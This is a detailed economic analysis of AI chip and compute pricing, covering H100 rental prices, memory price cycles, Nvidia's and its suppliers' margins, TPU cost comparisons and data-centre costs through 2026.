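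Whether these prices were below cost depends on the provider. Cheah puts the cost of setting up and operating an H100 at $50,000 or more, excluding electricity and cooling. He calculates that a provider loses money if the rent starts below $1.65 an hour and gradually falls by half over five years. Rent that starts at $1.65 averages $1.24 and brings in about $54,000, so his figures are at least consistent with each other. Providers who bought early also had higher costs to recover. Patel and Nishball (2024) estimated in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* that an H100 server cost a small cloud company $256,000 to $270,000. A large one paid about $190,000 in 2025. The difference comes to roughly 20 cents per chip-hour over five years.

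The lowest auction prices were well below full cost, but most one-year contract prices were not. Even at their lowest, in October 2025, the middle of the range for one-year contracts was $1.70, compared with a full cost of about $1.40. The glut shows that some owners and tenants will rent out chips at a loss, but it was too mild to show whether rents could fall as far as the running cost.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes owners who cared more about keeping their chips in use than about the price, because they expected newer chips to push rents down further. Prospective buyers could still decide not to buy, and Cheah advised them against H100s because a starting rent below $2.85 would earn them less than the stock market. In late 2024 many buyers were already planning for Blackwell instead. Investors stop adding capacity when the return is poor, which happens well before the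 rent falls to break-even.

The glut ended because demand caught up, and one-year contracts were back at $2.35 by March 2026. Limited supply then made the recovery steeper. Memory had become so expensive that server manufacturers raised their prices, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters because the expected return no longer justified the cost. Higher costs thus reduced new capacity and raised rents, which is how a long-run floor works.

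### The memory slump of 2023

Patel says memory prices were so low in 2023 that manufacturers were losing money.

The memory makers kept selling despite reporting losses for the same reason that a cloud company keeps an unprofitable H100 running. Most of the cost of a memory factory is in the building and the machines. Once those are paid for, the company is better off making memory at any price that covers materials, electricity and staff, even if that price would never pay for another factory. The reported losses include depreciation of the factories, so the makers may have been covering their running costs throughout.

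Memory makers could still avoid the cost of new factories, and they built none for three to four years. Prices recovered slowly, and the market became really strong only in 2025. By then AI companies needed far more memory, but the makers had no room for additional machines. According to Patel, they took another three to six months after prices rose to start building. A factory takes about two years to build, so he expects no meaningful new capacity until late 2027 or 2028.

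In the meantime, phone memory rose from $3 or $4 per gigabyte to about $12. SemiAnalysis put first-quarter 2026 contract prices for two common types of memory at roughly four and five times their level a year earlier.

The supply response to the losses of 2023 will therefore have taken four or five years. Over that time the price was first too low to pay for a new factory, then much higher than it needed to be. The cost of new capacity did pull the price back up, but it was closer to the price's long-term average than to its minimum.

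The slump also matters for the accelerator's own floor, because manufacturing cost includes whatever the designer pays for memory. That price can temporarily be too low to keep the memory makers in business, so a forecaster who measured manufacturing cost during a slump would set the long-run floor too low.

### When a better chip arrives

A customer who needs a certain amount of computation doesn't care what a chip cost to make. If two chips can do the same work, the customer will pay for each in proportion to its speed:

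rent of the old chip = rent of the new chip × (old chip's speed / new chip's speed).

The old chip's manufacturing cost doesn't appear in the formula. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) applied this reasoning to the H100 and the GB200 NVL72 in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*. They calculated that if the newer chip rented for $2.20 an hour, the H100 would have to rent for $0.98 to be equally attractive for training. That is still above the running cost of $0.63, so the owner would keep the H100 running, but the remaining $0.35 an hour would fall far short of recovering the purchase price.

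The next generation lowers the value again. Nvidia has been tripling or quadrupling performance every two years while raising the price by 50% to 100%. On that basis, Patel says an H100 that rented for $2 in 2024 would be worth $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027 if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of the newer chips. Another 30% drop would bring the rent to about $0.49. Owners would then retire H100s that still worked.

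The same comparison applies to new chips sold at manufacturing cost. Raymond James later estimated that an H100 cost about $3,100 to make and a B200 about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. If Nvidia sold it for $6,000, a buyer interested only in 16-bit speed would pay no more than about $2,640 for an H100, and Nvidia would lose about $460 on each one. The buyer would offer less than that, because the slower chips need more servers to do the same work.

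The cost of the newest chip is a ceiling on the price of compute from an older chip. It is a floor only on the price of compute as a whole, because nobody keeps adding capacity for long if rents don't cover the full cost of the newest chips.

The ceiling takes time to come down. In the model that Patel and colleagues use, each type of chip affects the market price in proportion to how many are installed, so a new design has little influence until many are installed. The new design also has to work, and in August 2025 Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, which had immature software and unreliable internal connections. They calculated that a GB200's total cost per hour was 1.6 times that of an H100, so any customer who got less than 1.6 times the speed was better off with the H100.

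Forecasts based on replacement cost did well while supply was growing. Patel and colleagues said in March 2025 that their April 2024 predictions of H100 rents had been accurate to within 2% to 3%. That month Jensen Huang joked about Hopper, the H100's generation: "When Blackwells start shipping in volume, you couldn't even give Hoppers away." Blackwells did ship in volume, but one-year H100 contracts never came near $0.98, and rents rose in 2026. The newer chip can hold down the price of the older one only if customers can get it, and there were not enough Blackwells to meet demand.

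### Which floor a forecast needs

A forecast of compute prices in 2031 should start from the cost of making the chips that companies will buy that year. By then, the purchase price of every accelerator now in use will be a sunk cost. If demand is still growing, someone will have to build new chips, and the price of compute will have to cover their cost, including the designer's cost of developing the next ones.

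The $6,400 cost of making a B200 is a starting point for estimating the floor on the price of compute, but the price can eventually fall below the level that cost implies. If a chip in 2031 costs $6,400 to make and is four times as fast, the manufacturing cost per FLOP will be a quarter of today's, and buyers won't pay more per FLOP for a B200 to cover what it cost to make.

The running cost of existing chips is a more useful floor for the next year or two, particularly if a glut develops. It is a poor basis for a long-range forecast, because nobody would buy another accelerator if rents covered only electricity, hosting and repairs. If demand for compute went into a long decline, however, the world might have enough chips for years, and the price could stay near the running cost until they wore out.

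Even with the right chip, manufacturing cost is only part of the long-run floor. If Nvidia had sold H100s at cost, each hour of use would have cost 8 cents for the chip and 63 cents to run it, plus the cost of the server and network. A forecast based on the chip alone would put the floor at about a ninth of the combined chip and running costs, and at an even smaller fraction of the total with the server and network included.

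## How far prices fall if the chip designer's margin shrinks

Nvidia could cut the price of a B200 by 82% and still cover what it pays its suppliers. An AI developer's costs would fall by much less, because Nvidia also has to pay for research and software, and much of the money spent on a data centre goes to other companies.

### What each step down in margin is worth

Suppose the manufacturing cost stays the same. Since price = cost / (1 − *m*), a fall in the margin from *m*₁ to *m*₂ divides the price by

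(1 − *m*₂) / (1 − *m*₁).

| Gross margin | Price ÷ manufacturing cost | Price of a B200 that costs $6,400 to make |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 6.7 | $42,700 |
| 82% | 5.6 | $35,600 |
| 75% | 4.0 | $25,600 |
| 65% | 2.9 | $18,300 |
| 50% | 2.0 | $12,800 |
| 25% | 1.3 | $8,500 |
| 0% | 1.0 | $6,400 |

At a price of $35,000, the B200's margin is about 82%, and removing it would divide the chip's price by about 5.5. Removing a 75% margin would divide a product's price by four.

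Each point of margin Nvidia gives up lowers the price by less than the one before. Cutting the margin from 75% to 50% halves the price, and Nvidia would then have to give up the entire remaining 50% to halve it again. A five-point cut lowers the price by a quarter if the margin starts at 85%, but by only 6% if it starts at 25%. Competition could therefore make chips much cheaper and still leave Nvidia with a higher margin than most manufacturers earn.

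The H100's gross margin has already shrunk slightly. Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024), in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*, put it above 85%. Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 for 2023 and $26,000 for 2025. If the chip cost $3,320 to make throughout, its margin fell from 89% to 87%, and buyers paid 13% less.

A lower margin helps buyers only if the price falls. If the B200's manufacturing cost rose from $6,400 to $8,750 and Nvidia kept charging $35,000, its margin would drop from 82% to 75% and its customers would save nothing. Nvidia has likewise guided to a lower margin for the next quarter because it is absorbing higher component costs on orders it has already accepted.

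### The same gain in years of progress

A price cut and a better chip both give the buyer more computation per dollar. A margin cut can therefore be expressed as the number of years chip designers would need to deliver the same improvement with better chips.

In August 2026 Epoch AI published a study of how fast that improvement has been. It covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese company Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch added up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divided it by what buyers spent on them:

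performance per dollar = Σ (peak performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold).

Performance here is in bit-operations per second. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars and cover the chip or module without its server. The formula adds up spending before dividing, so each chip affects the result in proportion to how much buyers spent on it.

A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Epoch's fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

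At 49% a year, the number of years that a price cut is worth is

ln(old price / new price) / ln(1.49).

| Change in margin, at constant cost | Price falls by a factor of | Years of progress at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 50% | 2 | 1.7 |
| 75% to 0% | 4 | 3.5 |
| 82% to 0% | 5.5 | 4.3 |

Epoch's confidence interval gives a range of 2.7 to 4.5 years around the 3.5-year estimate. At the slower rate since the early 2010s, with a doubling every two and a half years, a fourfold price cut equals five years of progress.

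Unlike ordinary progress, this gain comes only once. Performance per dollar is the product of two things:

performance per dollar = (performance / manufacturing cost) × (1 − *m*).

Engineers can keep raising the first term as long as they find ways to make better chips. The second term is 0.25 at a 75% margin and can't go above 1 unless Nvidia sells at a loss, so it can rise at most fourfold.

Suppose the falling margin contributed that factor of four evenly over five years, while technical progress continued to raise performance per dollar by 49% a year. Together they would raise it by 97% a year. In the sixth year growth would drop back to 49%, and extrapolating the 97% for another five years would overestimate performance per dollar by a factor of four.

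The 49% already includes some price changes of this kind. By Epoch's measure, the H100's performance per dollar rose by a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025, although the chip itself did not change. The price cut from $30,000 to $26,000 accounts for a 15% gain, and inflation accounts for most of the rest. If falling margins also contributed to the overall trend, technical progress was slower than 49%, and a future margin cut would equal more years of technical progress than the table shows.

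### What Nvidia has to cover besides manufacturing

Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to 25 October 2026 show how far research and overheads limit a price cut.

| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion |
| Cost of the products sold (25.2% of revenue) | $29.2 billion |
| Operating expenses, mainly research | $9.2 billion |
| **Revenue needed to cover both** | **$38.4 billion** |

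Selling the same products in the same quantities, Nvidia could have cut its prices by a factor of about three before making an operating loss, or by a factor of four if it had covered only the cost of the products. For the next quarter, Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion and operating expenses of about $11 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. At its forecast gross margin of 71% to 72%, it could cut prices by a factor of about 2.7 before making an operating loss.

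Cutting prices to a third would leave the chip designer's shareholders with no profit. If the company kept an illustrative 20% of revenue as operating profit, it would need $48 billion in revenue, and prices could fall by a factor of 2.4.

How far Nvidia can cut prices before it loses money depends on sales volume, as does its development cost per chip. If lower prices led customers to buy twice as many chips, Nvidia could cut prices by a factor of 3.4. If it lost half its sales to rivals in a price war, it could cut them only by a factor of 2.4.

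These figures start from a company-wide gross margin of about 75%, while the B200 seems to earn more than 80%. The lower margins that Epoch AI expects on other server and rack components could explain the gap. For example, if accelerators brought in two thirds of revenue at an 82% margin, a margin of about 60% on everything else would produce the company's average. Research spending doesn't explain the gap, because Nvidia counts it as an operating expense, which is not deducted in calculating gross margin.

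Graphics products for PCs and similar uses can explain only part of the difference. They brought in $9.8 billion, less than a tenth of total revenue. Even if their margin were only 50%, the rest of the company would average 77%, still well below the estimate for the B200. Most of the gap must come from the data-centre business or from errors in outsiders' estimates of the chip's cost and price.

A factor of 5.5 applies to the accelerator alone. Someone who buys a whole rack of Nvidia equipment pays different margins on different parts, so a factor of about four is a better starting point for a rack.

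### Chips that their owners get near cost

Google and Amazon already obtain accelerators without paying Nvidia's margin by using their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. Epoch AI had no selling price for either chip, so it used the procurement cost, which is what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, including those partners' profits.

| Accelerator | Performance per dollar, late 2025 (H100 = 1) | Price used |
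|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | Selling price |
| GB200 | 1.76 | Selling price |
| GB300 | 2.33 | Selling price |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | Procurement cost |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | Procurement cost |

Google gets 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar from a TPU v6e as a buyer gets from a GB300, and Amazon gets 1.9 times as much from Trainium2. Neither chip is faster than a GB300, so the advantage comes from the lower price Google and Amazon pay.

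Nvidia could close the whole gap between the GB300 and the TPU v6e by cutting its margin. If that margin is now 80%, cutting it to 50% would raise the GB300's score from 2.33 to about 5.8, level with the TPU. Sold at manufacturing cost, the GB300 would score nearly 12. The TPU is therefore good evidence that a price far below Nvidia's is physically and commercially possible, but it does little to show that Google can make computation more cheaply than Nvidia can.

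These two chips accounted for about $3 billion, or 5%, of the $60 billion of spending in Epoch's data for the last quarter of 2025, so they had little effect on the average.

The comparison favors in-house chips because procurement cost leaves out what Google and Amazon spend on designing the chips and writing software for them, whereas Nvidia's price has to cover both. Procurement cost also leaves out the profit the two companies make when they rent the chips to customers. An outsider can't buy a TPU v6e at the price used to calculate the 5.88 figure.

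The TPU v6e also has only two stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), compared with five in the H100 (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025, *TPUv7*). Memory is the most expensive part of a B200. A chip with less of it costs less per unit of peak speed at any margin, but is harder to use. *TPUv7* calls the v6e's performance for its cost unbeatable, provided that engineers can split a model across many chips in the right way.

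On the other hand, Epoch's scores understate how much useful work a dollar spent on TPUs buys if Google exaggerated peak speed less than Nvidia and AMD did. Nvidia and AMD calculate peak speed from the highest clock frequency a chip can reach, even if it can hold that frequency only briefly. In tests designed to maximise speed, Patel and colleagues got about 80% of the advertised peak from Hopper chips and a little over 70% from Blackwell. They argue that Google had less reason to exaggerate because for years it was its own main customer.

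### Broadcom's margin

Google doesn't get its TPUs at manufacturing cost either. Broadcom, a chip company, helps design them and sells Google the finished chips at a profit. Broadcom's margin limits how much Google can save by avoiding Nvidia.

In *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the case for custom chips to Nvidia's chief executive. He said that if Nvidia earns a 70% margin, a rival chip need only be "not more than 70% worse" than Nvidia's. This holds if the rival chip costs the same to make and its buyer pays only the manufacturing cost. The buyer then pays 30% of Nvidia's price and breaks even at 30% of the speed.

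Huang replied that makers of custom chips earn margins of 65%, and asked what the customer was really saving. On his figures, a custom chip would sell for 2.9 times its manufacturing cost and an Nvidia chip for 3.3 times. If both chips cost the same to make, the customer would save 14% by buying the custom chip, which would need at least 86% of the Nvidia chip's speed to be worth buying.

The saving depends heavily on the assumed 65% margin. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that Stacy Rasgon's analysis for the research firm Bernstein assumes about 50% for custom chips. At 50%, the saving rises from 14% to 40%, and the rival needs only 60% of the speed to match on price per FLOP. Huang has an obvious interest in the higher figure, though neither he nor Rasgon was quoting a contract that outsiders can check.

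Comparing only Broadcom's and Nvidia's margins on the chip also misses part of the saving. Patel and colleagues describe Broadcom's margin as hefty, but say Nvidia earns its larger margin on almost everything in the system, including ordinary processors, switches, network cards and cables. They estimate that Google's total hourly cost for Ironwood, the TPU generation after the v6e, is 44% lower than that of a GB200. Ironwood's peak speed and memory bandwidth are about 10% lower, so most of the cost advantage remains after adjusting for performance.

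### What outsiders pay for a TPU

Google has begun to sell TPUs as well as rent them, which is a better test of how competition affects prices. Its largest outside customer is the AI developer Anthropic, which committed to a million Ironwood TPUs in 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Broadcom will sell Anthropic 400,000 of them, in finished racks, for about $10 billion. Google will rent Anthropic the other 600,000 for about $42 billion.

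The sale works out at $25,000 per chip, including its share of the rack. For a GB200 in a rack, a large cloud company paid about $43,000. After allowing for Ironwood's 10% lower peak speed, Anthropic pays about 35% less for the same peak performance. This is a large discount, but nowhere near the factor of three that separates the TPU v6e from the GB200 in Epoch's scores. (The two comparisons involve different TPU generations, so part of the difference may come from the chips.)

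The rented chips cost $70,000 each over the whole contract, which is almost exactly five years of continuous rental at the $1.60 an hour that Patel and colleagues estimate Anthropic pays. They calculate that an hour can cost an outside customer up to 30% less than an hour on a GB200, compared with 44% less for Google itself. The outside customer therefore pays about a quarter more than Google for the same hour.

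SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* defines internal TCO (total cost of ownership) as the hourly cost of a chip to the company that designs and runs it, and external TCO as the cost to a customer, including the seller's margin. SemiAnalysis puts the internal cost of Google's Ironwood at $1.03 an hour and notes that the difference between internal and external TCO shows how much room Google has to lower its prices.

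In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) tested Ironwood on a 397-billion-parameter Alibaba model using 8-bit numbers. Under heavy load, an outside buyer of TPUs got 50% more tokens per dollar than a buyer of B200s. At Google's internal cost, the advantage was 77%. The ratio between the two results implies that the outside buyer's hourly cost was about $1.21, or 17% above Google's.

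This was the TPU's best result. At 100 tokens per second per user, its cost per token was only 19% below the B200's. Ironwood also has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia keeps its lead when customers accept the lower quality of 4-bit numbers. Ibarra and colleagues found that a GB300 rack that divided up the work in a more advanced way was about 30% ahead at medium response times, though Google had not yet finished the equivalent software for outside customers.

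Patel and colleagues claim that Anthropic's cost per useful training FLOP is 52% lower on rented TPUs than on GB300s, and that Google's own cost could be 62% lower. Both figures assume that TPUs reach 40% of their peak and GB300s only 30%. With equal utilisation, the savings would be 37% for Anthropic and 50% for Google. So a company that gets a good chip near cost may halve its full cost of training compute, and an outside customer may pay a little over a third less.

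The threat of TPUs may have lowered Nvidia's prices without lowering its reported margin. Patel and colleagues say OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it used any TPUs. Nvidia offered to invest in OpenAI, which they interpret as a way to avoid a price cut that would alarm Nvidia's shareholders. If the whole saving were a discount on products with a 75% margin, the effective margin would be 64%. Nvidia's reported gross margin would not reflect this, because investing in a customer doesn't reduce the revenue from selling it chips.

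Nvidia has not said whether it would accept lower margins to protect its market share from custom chips. When an analyst asked on the November 2026 earnings call, Colette Kress, the finance chief, avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware.

### From the chip to the data centre

Cutting Nvidia's margin would not lower the price of a data centre's power and cooling equipment. Rasgon estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre of GB200 racks costs about $35 billion. GPUs account for 39% of that, networking for 13% and CPUs for 3%. Close to a third of the cost is mechanical and electrical systems such as generators, transformers, backup power and cooling.

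If Nvidia's products make up a share *s* of the total and its margin is *m*, its gross profit is *s* × *m* of the total. Removing that profit divides the cost of the data centre by

1 / (1 − *s* × *m*).

Rasgon puts Nvidia's gross profit at about 29% of the data centre's total cost. Without it, the data centre would cost $25 billion, 1.4 times less.

Nvidia's own figures are higher. Huang said at a conference in Berlin that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion, including land, power and the building, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt was roughly $18 billion with Hopper and $25 billion with Grace Blackwell, the family that includes the GB200, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia’s quarter* (2026).

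Suppose that $22 billion of the cost of a $50 billion data centre goes to Nvidia, and that 75% of Nvidia's share is gross profit. Removing that $16.5 billion of profit would cut the data centre's cost by 33%, to $33.5 billion.

| Nvidia's gross profit as a share of the data centre's cost | Fall in total cost if the profit disappears |
|---|---|
| 25% (a low case) | 1.33 times |
| 29% (Rasgon) | 1.41 times |
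| 33% ($22 billion at a 75% margin, out of $50 billion) | 1.49 times |

A fourfold cut in the price of Nvidia's products therefore makes the whole data centre only about 1.3 to 1.5 times cheaper. The B200 figures used earlier give a similar result. Removing $28,600 of gross profit from the $80,000 it costs to buy and house one chip reduces the total by a factor of about 1.6.

A partial cut in the margin lowers prices less than removing it entirely. Rasgon calculates that a builder using custom chips with a 50% margin, instead of Nvidia's at 70%, could buy nearly 19% more racks for the same money. In the $50 billion example, cutting Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50% would save $11 billion, reducing the cost of the data centre by a factor of 1.3.

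Upfront cost slightly understates the effect of removing Nvidia's profit, because chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than buildings. In Epoch AI's cost model, each dollar spent on servers and networking costs the owner 24 cents a year, compared with 13 cents for a dollar spent on the building. Applying those rates to Rasgon's data centre and adding $0.9 billion a year in running costs gives an annual cost of about $7.7 billion. Without Nvidia's profit, it would be $5.2 billion, about a third less.

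Nvidia's share is growing, however. SiliconANGLE reports that the company expects about $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt from Vera Rubin, as it sells more of the processors and networking equipment around the accelerators. If all of that came out of a $50 billion data centre, removing a 75% margin would cut the site's cost by a factor of 2.5, to $20 billion. That reduction is probably too large, because paying Nvidia $40 billion would leave only $10 billion for everything else, and Epoch AI allows $14 billion for the building, power and cooling alone.

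Foxconn's estimate gives a more plausible limit. Its $47 billion Vera Rubin data centre contains about $32 billion worth of racks. If Nvidia received all of that money, removing its margin would roughly halve the cost of the site. The actual fall would be smaller, because Foxconn and other suppliers have to earn something too. The range of 1.3 to 1.5 therefore fits data centres with Blackwell chips, and the fall could be larger for the next generation.

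The comparison with years of progress also changes at this level. If Nvidia halved the price of a $35,000 B200, the $80,000 total would fall to $62,500, or by 22%, because the other costs would stay the same. If it instead doubled the chip's speed at the same price and power consumption, a developer would need half as many chips, servers and buildings for the same computation, and the total cost would fall by 50%.

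A 1.5-fold fall in total cost equals only about one year of progress at 49% a year, if that progress comes entirely from faster chips that need no more power, cooling or networking than the old ones. If those needs grew in line with speed, faster chips would not reduce these costs per FLOP, and removing the margin would again equal 3.5 years of progress. Real chips do need more with each generation, and the true figure lies between one and 3.5 years.

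## The suppliers' profits inside the manufacturing cost

The $6,400 that Nvidia pays for the parts of a B200 includes large profits for its suppliers. SK Hynix, one of the three HBM makers, kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit (what is left after manufacturing, research and overheads) in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia kept about 67%, according to the accounts quoted in the previous section. Even if competition eliminated Nvidia's profit, buyers would still be paying for its suppliers' profits.

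### Who gets the $6,400

Four companies receive more than 90% of the money. The table divides the cost of failed packages between the memory and the dies lost in them.

| Part of the B200 | Supplier | Cost, including losses |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | $3,650 |
| Logic dies | TSMC | $1,150 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | $1,100 |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | Various | $500 |
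| **Total** | | **$6,400** |

Memory makers get 57% and TSMC gets 35%. The B200 is fairly typical. Across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI found that logic dies stayed at 13% to 14% of spending on parts between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and memory rose from 52% to 63%. Memory's share could have been as high as 62% at the start and as low as 54% at the end, in which case it didn't rise, but only if several separate estimates were all wrong in the least favourable direction.

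Newer chips carry more memory, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out, and this caused more of that rise than higher prices did. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on parts grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

The suppliers' margins have risen over the past year.

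| Company | Measure | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Operating margin | 47% | 80% |
| TSMC | Operating margin | 51% | 59% |
| TSMC | Gross margin | 59.5% | 66.4% |
| ASML | Gross margin | 51.6% | 57.5% |

The SK Hynix figures come from the company's own results, SK Hynix (2025) and SK Hynix (2026). TSMC's gross margins are from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, and its operating margins are calculated from the accounts in The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). ASML's latest margin is from ASML (2026), and its earlier one is from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* attributes the consumer unit's revenue to price rises, since it was the only part of Micron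 to ship less memory than before.

SK Hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in a year, from 24.4 to 104.6 trillion won. Its costs, including research and overheads, rose by only 63%, from 13.1 to 21.3 trillion won. About 90% of the extra revenue was therefore profit. That would have been very unlikely if the company had mainly sold more memory at the old prices.

### What a B200 costs without its suppliers' profits

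The supplier-stripped cost is the manufacturing cost after removing these profits as well. Calculating it requires margins from the same period as the prices. Epoch's B200 estimate assumes $15 per gigabyte for HBM, a 2025 price, so SK Hynix's 47% margin from that year is a better match than the recent 80%. For TSMC, the calculation uses 50%, the midpoint of the 49% to 51% operating margin range that TSMC (2025) forecast for the last quarter of 2025.

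The last column puts back a 20% margin, for reasons explained below.

| Part | Nvidia pays | Margin removed | Supplier's cost | Price at a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $3,650 | 47% | $1,930 | $2,420 |
| Logic dies | $1,150 | 50% | $580 | $720 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 50% | $550 | $690 |
| Everything else | $500 | none | $500 | $500 |
| **Total** | **$6,400** | | **about $3,600** | **about $4,300** |

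Removing all supplier profit lowers the cost of a B200 by 44%, to $3,600. This still includes the suppliers' research and the depreciation of their factories, which is the cost of buildings and machines spread over the years they are in use. Both are necessary costs, because suppliers need factories to make chips and research to develop the next manufacturing process. Removing gross margins instead of operating margins would be a mistake, because it would also remove spending on research and overheads. That spending accounts for most of the gap between TSMC's gross and operating margins, which is about eight percentage points.

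But $3,600 is too low for a long-run floor, because it leaves investors in chip factories with no return. A manufacturer with $2 of capital for every $1 of annual sales needs a 20% operating margin to earn 10% a year on that capital. Allowing that margin raises the total to about $4,300, a third less than Nvidia pays. The chip's share of the cost of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run priced earlier would then be $24 million instead of $35 million.

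The 20% should be an average over good and bad years. The memory makers lost money in 2023, so part of what they earned in 2025 made up for that. TSMC also needs some of its profit to grow. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that the company invested $13.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, half of its operating profit. SK Hynix, by contrast, is earning far more than it can use. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company will return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, nearly seven times as much as for 2025, although some of that comes from selling its stake in another chipmaker.

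The margin on HBM is the weakest input. SK Hynix's 47% margin covers everything it sells, and HBM may well have been more profitable than the rest. If the HBM margin was 60%, the stripped cost falls from $3,600 to $3,100, or from $4,300 to $3,700 with the 20% return.

ASML's profit enters the manufacturing cost indirectly, through depreciation on the machines it sells to chipmakers. Its operating profit of $5.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 equalled about 5% of the combined revenue of TSMC and SK Hynix, and some of that profit came from other customers. Removing it would probably lower the manufacturing cost of a B200 by no more than a few hundred dollars.

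### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM began to run short in 2025. Until early that year, TSMC's packaging capacity had been the main limit on AI chip production. As TSMC expanded that capacity, chip designers needed more memory for the extra packages. By the second half of 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were using nearly all the HBM in the world, according to Epoch.

HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and phones, and is made in the same factories as ordinary DRAM. The memory makers moved production towards HBM and server memory, which reduced the supply of ordinary DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and that analysts projected a further 58% to 63% in the second. Together these increases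 would triple the price in six months. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by nearly another 30% in the third quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026).

HBM prices rose much less at first, because buyers had agreed on them in advance. Samsung and SK Hynix had raised their 2026 prices for HBM3E, the type in the B200, by close to 20%. That would raise Epoch's figure from $15 to $18 per gigabyte and bring the cost of a B200 to about $7,100.

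The gap between the two increases gives the memory makers a reason to charge more for HBM. A gigabyte of HBM uses roughly four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. When phone memory sold for $3 or $4 per gigabyte, the makers could earn $12 to $16 by using the area for one gigabyte of HBM to make phone memory instead, which was close to the price of HBM. With phone memory at about $12, they could earn $48 from the same area. Long contracts and the need to keep valued customers may hold HBM prices well below that, but $30 per gigabyte is plausible.

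At $30 per gigabyte, the memory in a B200 would cost $2,880 more. If 80% of packages pass their test, the increase per good chip is $2,880 ÷ 0.8 = $3,600, and the manufacturing cost rises from $6,400 to about $10,000. At manufacturing cost, the chip's share of the training run rises from $35 million to $55 million, though the chip is no faster. The supplier-stripped cost does not change, since the memory is no harder to make.

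A shortage can therefore raise manufacturing cost by more than half, and the cost can come down again when the shortage ends. To estimate a floor for 2031, a forecaster would do better to start from $4,300 and allow for technical progress than to start from what Nvidia is paying for memory this year.

### Who pays for dearer memory

If the cost of a $35,000 B200 rises from $6,400 to $10,000, the effect on buyers depends on how Nvidia responds.

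| Nvidia's response | New price | Price increase | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs the whole cost | $35,000 | 0% | 71% |
| Adds the extra $3,600 to the price | $38,600 | 10% | 74% |
| Keeps its margin at 82% | $54,700 | 56% | 82% |

In the middle row, Nvidia's margin shrinks by eight points while its customers pay 10% more.

Something like the middle row seems to be happening. In August 2026 Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% and forecast 74% for the following quarter, 71% to 72% for the quarter after that, and 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the finance chief, blamed "extreme pricing conditions" in memory. She said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise again in 2027. The expected recovery depends on price increases that Nvidia has already made but that don't yet show in its results.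 On the November earnings call, according to NDTV Profit, Kress repeated that the current quarter would be the low point.

In the same month, the companies that assemble servers for Microsoft, Google and Oracle told them that systems with Nvidia chips would in many cases cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%*. The sources were anonymous, and Nvidia didn't comment. The increase depends on the chip generation and the amount of memory.

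Nvidia can earn as much or more per system at a lower margin if it raises its prices. Suppose a system sells for $100 at a 75% margin, which leaves $75 of gross profit. At a 72.5% margin, Nvidia would make the same $75 by charging about $103.50, and $83 by charging $115. Server prices include parts that other companies sell, so Nvidia's own prices may be going up by less than 15%, but any increase above 3.5% would still raise its profit per system.

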